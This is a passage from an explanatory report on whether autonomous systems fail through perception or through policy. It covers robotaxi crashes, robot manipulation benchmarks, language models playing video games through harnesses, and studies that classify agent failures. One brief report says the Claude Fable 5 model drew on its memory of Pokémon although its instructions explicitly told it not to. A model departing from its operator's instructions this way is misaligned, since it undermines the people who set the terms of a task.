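Waymo has said its software "immediately detected" the child and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) also quotes the company's claim that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

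### Stopping distance and the choice of speed

A car that starts at speed v, takes a time t to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate a needs a stopping distance of

v × t + v² / (2a).

The first part is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the distance covered while braking. At v = 7.6 metres per second (17 mph), with t = 0.2 seconds and a = 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car stops in 1.5 + 3.6, or about 5.1 metres. The delay and the braking rate are illustrative assumptions, not figures from Waymo.

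With the same values, a car that has slowed to 6 mph has travelled about 4.7 metres since the child came into view. The table shows what would happen at other speeds if she appeared at that distance.

| Initial speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 2.2 m | Car stops first |
| 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 4.1 m | Car stops first |
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 5.1 m | About 6 mph |
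| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10.1 m | About 21 mph |

A difference of 2 mph is enough to turn a stop into a collision. The table is only approximate, because a slower car would have been further back when she stepped out, and she might have crossed before it arrived. Halving the reaction delay to 0.1 seconds could also have prevented the impact, because it saves about 0.8 metres, enough for a car at 17 mph to stop in the available space. But at the permitted 25 mph, even a car with no delay would need 7.8 metres to stop.

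The formula can also be turned round to find the highest safe speed for a given distance d to the nearest place where someone could emerge:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

For d = 4.7 metres, this gives 7.2 metres per second, or about 16 mph, and for d = 2 metres, 4.3 metres per second, or just under 10 mph. Before the child appears, the only protection is the planner's policy on how fast to drive near hidden spaces and how much room to leave beside parked or waiting vehicles.

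A car that slowed below 10 mph beside every parked vehicle would be nearly useless on many streets and might provoke other drivers into dangerous overtaking. One compromise, based on the braking threshold discussed earlier, is to slow more where a hidden person is more likely. A school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard in view, is about as clear a case for slowing down as a planner will meet. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" there, which is a question about the car's driving policy.

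Waymo's comparison with a human driver supports the view that the car reacted faster than a person would have. It is only weak evidence about whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph, because the modelled driver is in the same situation and so presumably approaches at the same speed. On the illustrative values, a person who hit the girl at 14 mph would have started to brake about half a second after she appeared, which is quick, so the model does not seem to underestimate how fast people react. But with the same reaction time, a person who had approached at 12 mph would have stopped in about 4.3 metres, before reaching her.

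In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, the cars may be missing signs or following a policy that tolerates speeding, and video of the speeding alone would not show which.

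### A wrong answer in Austin

Eleven days before the Santa Monica collision, another empty Waymo car passed a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

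The car then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt.

The car's own perception was mostly right, since it had stopped and sent a query about the correct possibility, but a human agent replied with false information. If the agent counts as part of the system's perception, this was a perception error, because driving on would have been reasonable if the signals had been off. A correct reply would presumably have kept the car stopped.

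A more cautious policy might have kept it there too. Suppose the car had been 90% confident that the bus was loading, and that remote agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is still loading is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a usually reliable answer need not overrule strong sensor evidence. A 32% chance of driving past children crossing to a bus is far above the 1% threshold in the earlier example, and waiting causes only a short delay. The car could have sent the question again or waited until the arms folded in. The NTSB has not published how confident the car was or what the agent could see.

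The school district had already reported several similar incidents that school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The January incident happened after that recall, and the district reported another incident two days later.

### The pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It misread the collision and started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph.

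Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to NHTSA the following month. The software had classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, and in some circumstances it was designed to pull out of the traffic lane after such an impact. The immediate cause was therefore a perception error. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor knock from another vehicle, but it would have been indefensible if the software had correctly located the woman.

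Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's side cameras had a view of her feet and lower legs. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car also had evidence from a moment earlier, because a person had been directly in front of it and had not come out on either side. Unlike the CoinRun agent that jumped into a buzzsaw, a car has memory to store such evidence, so its software can treat a person who disappears at the moment of impact as probably still there.

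The policy could also have allowed for doubt about the collision. Staying still blocks a lane for a while, but moving off with someone underneath can kill them, so a car should be almost certain that nobody is there before it moves. Cruise recalled 950 cars and reported that the new software would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. That result alone doesn't show whether the new software would have recognised the woman under the car or just been less likely to pull over.

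## Robot policies tested by changing the scene, 2023 to 2026

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The man worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor when its arm pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cited a news agency report, based on police information, that the robot appeared to have identified him as a box. asiae.co.kr's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* also attributed this explanation to the police.

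Police soon gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station said that the machine was not an advanced AI robot but one that "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". An officer speaking anonymously denied that it had confused a human with a box. Security video indicated that the man had approached holding a box, which had probably triggered the arm. According to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, police thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault. The victim's job, his injuries and the type of machine are well established, but what triggered the arm is not, because both explanations date from the first two days of the investigation.

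The sensor may have misclassified the man as a box, or it may have correctly detected the box he was holding. In the second case, a better box detector would not have saved him. The machine would have needed a way to detect people or a rule against moving while someone was within reach. Repeating the approach with a dummy, with and without a box, could help separate the two explanations. Researchers have run many such comparisons on robots that learn their behaviour.

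### Finding a chair in a real home

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) sent a wheeled robot into six unfamiliar homes to find objects such as a chair, a bed or a toilet. They compared three systems over 60 attempts each. The classical system built a map, explored the nearest unknown area and headed for the object after detecting it. The modular system built the same kind of map, but a trained network chose where to search. The end-to-end system used one network to turn images directly into moves.

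| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The simulator used 3D scans of homes, and its images differed from those of a real camera. Gervet and colleagues measured how this difference affected segmentation models, which mark the pixels belonging to each object. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model trained on simulated images scored 0.45 in simulation but 0.10 on real images.

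The modular system largely avoided this problem because the network that chose where to search received a map instead of camera images. The map showed the home from above, divided into 5-centimetre squares with labels such as "couch" or "obstacle". A couch looks much the same on that map whether the home is real or simulated. The engineers could also use a segmentation model trained on real photographs without retraining the rest of the system. The end-to-end network received the camera images, so unfamiliar colours and textures could affect every move, and the errors could accumulate over a long search.

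The end-to-end figures of 77% in simulation and 23% in real homes come from different versions of the network. The version that scored 77% failed all ten attempts in the one real home where the researchers tested it. The version they tested in all six homes fell from 48% in simulation to 23%, a smaller drop than the headline comparison suggests.

Some of the end-to-end failures also look like policy errors. The robot often detected the object but did not stop close enough to it, and it kept returning to places it had already searched. Gervet and colleagues did not test an end-to-end network that received only labelled images. Such a test would have shown more directly how much the change in pixels contributed to the failures.

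Even for the modular system, the simulation was a poor guide to what needed improving. Segmentation errors caused more than half of the system's failures in simulation but none in the real homes, where the depth sensor caused five of the six failures. Mirrors and television screens caused errors in the sensor's readings, and noise could make an open doorway look blocked.

### Changing one factor at a time

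A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. Many compare their models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. A model can therefore score over 90% by repeating movements it has practised.

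Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one of seven factors at a time. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three of the ten models they tested.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
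| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout of objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Some of the changes were substantial, although Fei and colleagues describe them as modest. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene.

Moving the camera doesn't change the objects or the correct arm movement, so the resulting failures probably begin with how the network interprets the image. Changing the arm's starting pose leaves the objects in place but requires a different movement. Those failures look more like policy errors, although the new pose also changes the camera image.

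A second camera explains much of the resistance to changes in lighting. OpenVLA has only a camera that views the whole scene, while OpenVLA-OFT also has one on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to nearly zero.

The resistance to rewording is less reassuring, because some models hardly used the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT with a blank instruction. The model still succeeded 96% of the time in LIBERO's object tasks, where the scene reveals which task to perform. In the goal tasks, where the same scene can go with several instructions, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12%.

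### Editing distractions out of the image

Irrelevant objects can also disrupt a robot. BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA", is a method that edits such objects out of the camera image while the robot is operating. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, describe how it works. A general vision-language model, GPT-4o, lists the objects and background areas that don't matter to the task, and a segmentation model finds their pixels. BYOVLA then blurs each irrelevant object in turn and measures how much the robot's planned movement changes. In simplified form, the sensitivity to region r is

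Δ(r) = average of ‖a − a′‖,

where a is the arm's planned displacement with the original image, a′ is its planned displacement with the region blurred, and the average covers the planned steps. If blurring an object shifts the plan by at least 2 millimetres, an image editor replaces the object with plausible background. BYOVLA tests background areas with added noise instead of blur, and recolours them if necessary.

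Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real arm in a toy kitchen. The Octo model normally put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a doughnut lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to 67%. OpenVLA normally put an aubergine in a pot every time, but its success rate fell by 40% in a cluttered scene. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 percentage points of that loss. OpenVLA was tested in only 15 trials, so this gain amounts to three or four extra successes.

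For Octo, erasing every irrelevant object did not restore normal performance. The researchers suggest this is because Octo was trained in cluttered kitchens, so heavily edited images looked less like its training data. A gradient-based saliency method also failed because it missed most of the objects that affected Octo's movements. For OpenVLA, erasing every irrelevant object worked about as well as erasing only those flagged by the sensitivity test, so the test added little.

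None of the distracting objects in these experiments required the arm to take a different path. The scenes were also static, and BYOVLA normally chose what to edit only once, at the start. In an ordinary kitchen, the arm may have to avoid an object that is irrelevant to the instruction. If BYOVLA erased a person's hand, it would create a missed detection.

### Grasping an object that has gone

Fei and colleagues found that extra objects hardly affected several of the newer models, but moving the target caused large drops in performance. Zhou and colleagues asked a robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, but put a can of alphabet soup where the bottle normally stood. The arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm closed on air. The arm also made nearly the same movement as usual when the instruction was a string of random letters.

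Zhou and colleagues describe the first two results as hallucinations of perception. A robot that grasps at an empty place may have falsely detected the bottle, or its network may have memorised the movement and repeated it without registering any bottle. The movement alone is not enough to tell which happened. These trials were illustrations, without success counts.

Other tests suggest that OpenVLA-OFT, at least, repeats a memorised movement. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), it lifted the usual object in 90% of trials with a blank instruction. When told to lift a different object in the same scene, it never did, and lifted the usual one in 94% of trials. The usual object was present, so the error can be explained without a false detection. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found a less extreme pattern across several models, whose grasps clustered around both the requested object and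 the one from training.

Yet the models still rely partly on the camera image. In *VLA-Trace* (2026), replacing the target's pixels with background lowered the success rate by 76 percentage points for π0.5, a newer model related to π0, and by 60 points for OpenVLA-OFT. A robot might therefore follow a memorised route to the usual place but need to see the object to complete the grasp.

Grant and colleagues examined the internal activity behind these movements. During one task, they recorded activity from the part of π0.5 that generates movement, then inserted it when the model was given a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was lower for two other models, GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) and SmolVLA (52.1%).

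They also tried this on a real arm after moving the original object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it either picked up the wrong block or grasped nothing. The inserted activity therefore specified a place rather than an object. But this activity came from a run with the object at the old position, so the test doesn't show what the model would have done without the insertion.

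### A robot that locates the object but reaches elsewhere

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether each model had located the moved object. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models almost always went to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the object itself in 42 of 200 episodes.

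The researchers then kept the training scene but requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the place they associated with the scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in the training task for that object. The instruction did affect where the π models moved, but mostly because they associated the object with a place.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the networks had located the object by measuring attention, the weight that a network gives one part of its input when processing another. When they moved a wine bottle, π0.5's attention to the image while processing the bottle's name shifted to the new position, but the attention of π0 and π0-FAST did not. Attention alone could not show whether π0.5 used the new position.

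The researchers therefore blocked connections inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the movement directly, or through the image by helping the network find the named object. The table uses a stricter count that excludes grasps the robot could have made by recalling another task.

| Connection blocked | Moved objects reached, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

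π0.5 was therefore using the object's new position, but the direct connection often pulled the arm back to the old one. With that connection blocked, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. Ordinary tests had hidden the conflict because both routes led to the same place. The demonstrations had given the network little reason to prefer one over the other, much as the dashboard light and the road both predicted braking in the example of causal confusion.

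A network that locates a moved object but still reaches for its old place makes a policy error. The evidence for π0 points more towards a perception error, because its attention did not follow moved objects and blocking either connection did not help. π0.5 failed in different ways with different objects, so the same movement to the wrong place can have different causes even in one model. Its attention picked out the soup and the butter by name, but hardly distinguished the barbecue sauce from other objects.

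Zhang and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a repair that needs no further training. Let v be the velocity that the network predicts as it generates a movement. Let g be the part of v that disappears when image processing cannot use the object names, and d the part that disappears when the direct connection is blocked. The corrected velocity is

v′ = v + 5g − d.

In LIBERO-PRO's object tasks with moved targets, this raised the share of targets reached from 22.0% to 52.6% and the share of tasks completed from 16.6% to 40.8%. Results improved for the soup and butter but not for the barbecue sauce, as expected from the diagnosis. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

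The researchers used a form of oracle substitution to test how much the repair could be improved. When targets were more than 30 centimetres from their usual place, the corrected robot succeeded 50% of the time. Replacing g with a push in the true direction of the target raised this to 81%. A stronger internal signal of the target's direction would therefore prevent many of the remaining misses, but not all.

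### How much broader training helps

One possible explanation for the models' fragility is that their training demonstrations were too similar. Fei and colleagues tested this by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated system generated the training scenes and the tests, so the gains do not show how well the model would handle a kind of change that was absent from its training.

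Zhou and colleagues also found that π0.5, which had trained on more diverse data, handled moved objects better. It succeeded in 38% of trials in the goal tasks, where OpenVLA and π0 always failed. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference in attention between π0.5 and π0 existed before either model trained on LIBERO. This fits the explanation that broader training preserved the ability to locate named objects, although the models also differ in design.

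The best models now score higher than those tested in 2025. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 percentage points above π0.5. Its model reached 96.2% with changed starting poses, which most of the 2025 models had failed to handle. It was trained without the large-scale robot data that some competitors used, so more robot data is not the only way to improve. According to the paper, the method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

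Other gains depend on the base model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied its method, JAM, to two base models and compared each with a baseline on the same 1,506 tasks. When the cameras were moved, JAM succeeded on 71 tasks where the baseline for one model failed, and failed on 9 where that baseline succeeded. For the other model, the figures were 31 and 28, a net gain of only 3 tasks.

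Robot policies still often fail when target objects are moved. In the November 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 completed 85.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks with altered layouts, but only 31.7% of LIBERO-PRO tasks with relocated objects. Their correction raised the LIBERO-PRO figure to 44.7%, and RSS, a method that requires extra training, reached 46.1%. All three versions scored over 95% on the original LIBERO tasks.

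## Language models that play games from the screen, 2024 to 2026

Robot policies output movements directly, but a general-purpose language model needs extra software to turn its text into button presses. Each turn, the software sends the model a screenshot, sometimes with a written description of the game. The model describes the screenshot and its plan, then names a button such as "up" or "A". The software presses that button in an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console.

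Developers call this software a harness. A model can process only a limited amount of text and images at once, so harnesses for long games usually let it keep notes or summaries of earlier turns. Some also provide route-finding tools or read the game's true state from the console's working memory (RAM). Telling the model exactly where the walls are is a partial oracle substitution, so a model that wins with this help may still perceive the screen poorly.

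### Pokémon with help from the console's memory

In early 2025 David Hershey, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, began streaming its model Claude playing *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s game about exploring a world and battling with creatures. He told Engadget in *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks. After more than a month and several runs, Claude had not finished the game.

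Claude handled the text well, including the battles, but often misread the coarse pixels that showed its surroundings. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* quotes Hershey as saying that Claude was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all" and would try to walk into walls. As justismills explains in *The Blackout Strategy*, the harness compensated by marking on the screenshot where Claude could walk, supplying its location from RAM, and offering a tool that walked to a chosen coordinate. But *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on *Pokémon Red* with Hershey's basic harness, reports that Claude 3.7 almost never used the navigation tool at first.

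Joel Zhang, an independent developer, streamed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Pokémon Red*. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run, with a fixed harness and a newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours.

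Gemini did very well on tests of real-world images but struggled to use the raw pixels of the game. The harness therefore turned information from RAM into text. It kept a map of every square Gemini had explored, labelled each by type, such as ground, water or grass, and marked the exits to other areas. Separate copies of Gemini, with their own instructions, planned routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles.

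Joel Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them. The run was therefore mainly a test of planning from an accurate description. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made slower progress with the same harness and often failed to find even simple paths. Both models had the same map, so better visual perception probably does not explain the difference.

### The search for Tea

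In *Pokémon Blue*, a guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, he wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini repeatedly concluded that it needed the Tea, which does not exist in *Pokémon Blue*, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

Gemini searched for the Tea on the false assumption that the item was elsewhere in the game, an error that *Gemini 2.5* traces to knowledge of the remakes. A viewer might mistake this for a spurious detection, but nothing suggests that Gemini detected the Tea on the screen. It could have identified every wall, door and character there correctly and still searched for the item.

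Gemini would have kept searching even with an oracle that described the screen, so this is a policy error by the definitions used here. Its immediate goal of getting past the guard was correct. The classification depends on what the oracle includes, as it does for KataGo's misjudged stones, because a complete list of the items in the game would have exposed the mistake.

For the second run, Joel Zhang told Gemini to play as someone new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Gemini then avoided several false beliefs of this kind. This supports the diagnosis but does not prove it, because the model and the harness had also changed. The instruction may also have stopped Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few critical points.

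The harness also stored Gemini's goals and summaries and sent them back on later turns, so a mistake that appeared in several of them could take a very long time to correct. *Gemini 2.5* calls this "context poisoning". The blogger qingze describes a more extreme case in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). A small model wrote in its notes that every direction of movement failed, then relied on the note instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns. The commercial cars that remembered planted road signs also retained false information, but theirs had come from the camera.

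### Adding images to an accurate description

The Pokémon runs changed too many things at once to show how much poor vision hurts a model's performance. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) made a more controlled comparison using six games. Models received either a text description of the current situation or the same description plus an image. The table shows average progress, where 100% would mean completing every task.

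| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.64% | 35.48% |
| GPT-4o | 32.34% | 22.56% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.29% | 20.99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.00% | 25.76% |

GPT-4o and Llama did worse with the image, although the text still contained the information they needed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the extra input confused them. Claude did better, perhaps because its developers had trained it to operate computers from screenshots.

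Gemini's gain with images is probably an artefact of averaging different sets of games. One of the six games, TextWorld, has no images, so the second column appears to average only the other five. Gemini scored zero on TextWorld because Google's software wrongly flagged the prompts as unsafe. Without that game, its text-only average would be 21.00 × 6/5 = 25.2%, almost the same as its score with images.

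The text-only condition is close to an oracle substitution, but even the best models made less than a third of the possible progress in it. Most of the remaining failures must have causes other than perception, such as poor planning. In NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked separately. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". *BALROG* had no condition with images alone, so its results cannot show how many failures the accurate description prevented.

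### Switching the perception aid on and off

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closer to that measurement. For four grid-based games, its perception aid replaced the image with a text table of objects and coordinates taken from the game itself. A separate memory aid recorded recent moves and lessons from earlier mistakes. The table shows average scores over three runs of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

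| Model | No aids | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini and o4-mini could plan much better than their scores from raw images suggested, and the memory aid alone did not help them. GPT-4o scored zero even with the true layout. It may still have misread the images, because correcting perception alone does not help a model that also cannot solve the puzzle. Claude gained more from the two aids together than from either one alone, which suggests that both weaknesses limited its performance, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs and the scores varied widely.

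The result was different in 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles. GPT-4o scored 70.4 without aids, 73.3 with the perception aid and 107.0 with the memory aid, while random moves scored 100.4. Misreading the numbers was therefore not its main problem in this game.

The other two games, *Super Mario Bros* and the courtroom drama *Ace Attorney*, had no such table. OpenAI's o3 model described their images in words instead, and the perception aid made less difference. o3 could misread the images too.

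### Raw frames only

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games, three of them secret, giving them only raw frames, basic instructions and their own notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the best overall score, 0.48%. Each reached one checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8% of that game, and scored zero on the other nine.

One of those zeros was Gemini's score on *Pokémon Crystal*, a game very similar to the one it finished with Joel Zhang's harness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to that harness's special tools for navigation and memory, and to its developer's interventions during the run. The difference therefore shows how much the whole harness mattered, but not how much of its value came from correcting perception.

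Slow responses were another problem, because most of the games kept running while the model thought. In a version that paused three of the games, the best score was 1.6%. Claude's and Gemini's averages rose only because their 4.8% on *Kirby's Dream Land* was averaged over three games instead of ten. GPT-4o did improve, because it reached the checkpoint worth 4.8% only when the game paused. Models also got further with pauses in a more detailed count by hand, but none got past the very beginning of a game.

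Zhang and colleagues also built three simple practice games. In one, Claude and Gemini clicked all ten targets, so they could locate a marker on a plain screen. When they had to drag a marker along a visible path, Claude completed one of ten levels and Gemini completed none. A person using the same controls completed all the practice games, so a faulty interface probably doesn't explain the models' failures.

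Some failures in the full games were clearly perceptual. In *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash mistook a dead enemy for a live one and used up its ammunition shooting it. The cause is less clear in a *Zelda* game, where GPT-4o saw an earlier frame in which it stood beside a character and wrongly concluded that they had already spoken. It may have seen the character correctly but made a mistake in reasoning.

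Another failure in *Zelda* is harder to classify. Every model identified the door at the bottom of the screen but kept pressing "down" wherever its character stood. Zhang and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. But reaching the door also requires locating the character, and if the models got that wrong, the cause was at least partly perceptual. Supplying the character's coordinates as text would help separate the two explanations.

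### Finishing Pokémon from screenshots

Claude finally beat *Pokémon Red* in 2026. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes the win to gradual improvements in memory and spatial reasoning, and to tools such as one for saving screenshots. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had finished *FireRed* using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools.

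Anthropic did not publish the harness or say how many attempts the model needed, so qingze built a similar harness. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This is far beyond what the models of 2025 achieved from raw frames. Since the harness supplied no coordinates, Fable 5 must have read the screen well enough to navigate.

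Fable 5's reasoning also showed that it remembered the game. At turn 78 it wrote that its rival was about to choose the creature Charmander. It also planned a parcel delivery, including which city to visit and whom to talk to, 141 turns before it received the parcel. The instructions had explicitly told it not to rely on such memories. Gemini had relied on prior knowledge and searched for an item that did not exist. In these cases Fable 5's memories were correct and it had less to work out from the screen, so finishing a famous game does not test vision alone.

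### New games and the effect of memory

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) uses new, abstract games to reduce the advantage of remembering a game. The games come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored under 1%.

Scores rose quickly but depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

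The documented difference between the harnesses is in memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. In a game without instructions, a player learns what a button does by pressing it and comparing the screens before and after, so a model that loses its reasoning may have to discover the same rule again.

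An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same effect. It scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with its reasoning kept and old material condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

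How the games are presented to the model is also disputed. Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models* reports that a custom harness from Duke raised Claude's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%. The benchmark's maintainers replied that the input format was not the limiting factor. A result from one game is not enough to settle the dispute, especially if the harness changed more than the format.

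Perception errors are unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's gap of about 37 points, because the same model read the screens well enough to score 99.9% with the adapted harness.

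## Measuring how much of agent failure is perception, 2025 to 2026

To measure how common perception errors are, several research groups have collected failures by agents built on language models and sorted them by cause. The share they attribute to perception ranges from 4% to more than 70%.

### Three ways of sorting failures

Yang and colleagues examined 110 failures by GPT-4o in two simulated environments from EMBODIEDBENCH. In household planning, the model chose ready-made actions such as "find an apple", and the simulator carried them out. In manipulation, the model specified the position and angle of a robot arm's gripper. The researchers sorted the errors by where they occurred in the model's written output. Mistakes in the image description counted as perception errors, mistakes in the reflection or reasoning as reasoning errors, and mistakes in the plan as planning errors. Perception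 accounted for 4% of errors in household planning and 33% in manipulation. Planning errors were the most common in both, at 55% and 44%.

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that controlled a simulated human body. In each of 1,218 episodes, a model had to find an object such as a sofa and walk to it, and in about half the episodes it also had to sit on the object. Every half second the model chose a simple movement, such as walking or turning. Separate software produced the motion and kept the body balanced, so no episode failed because the body fell over. A program sorted the failures by applying fixed rules to the logs. Among the failures to find the object, it attributed 23% to perception, meaning that the object had come into view but the model never mentioned it, and 38% to poor exploration.

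*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 datasets on tasks that agents perform, instead of running an agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55.7% correctly. The researchers then had it classify a sample of its own wrong answers, giving each a single cause. The table shows the most common cause in each area.

| Area | Most common cause | Share of errors |
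|---|---|---|
| Web and phone screens | Locating the wrong element | 78% |
| Games | Misreading the screen | 71% |
| Robotics | Confusing spatial relationships | 65% |
| Spatial planning | Misjudging the layout from the viewpoint | 62% |
| First-person video | Misreading motion | 39% |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that most of the errors arose before high-level planning. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in household planning, but the tasks in the two studies were very different.

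### How the task affects the share

GPT-4o made few perception errors in household planning partly because the task hardly required perception, so the 4% figure is not evidence that it sees well. It succeeded in 56.3% of episodes with images and 58.0% without them. The simulator took it to any object it named and reported when an action failed. In other tasks, removing the images cut success from 28.9% to 16.2% in manipulation and from 57.7% to 17.4% in navigation.

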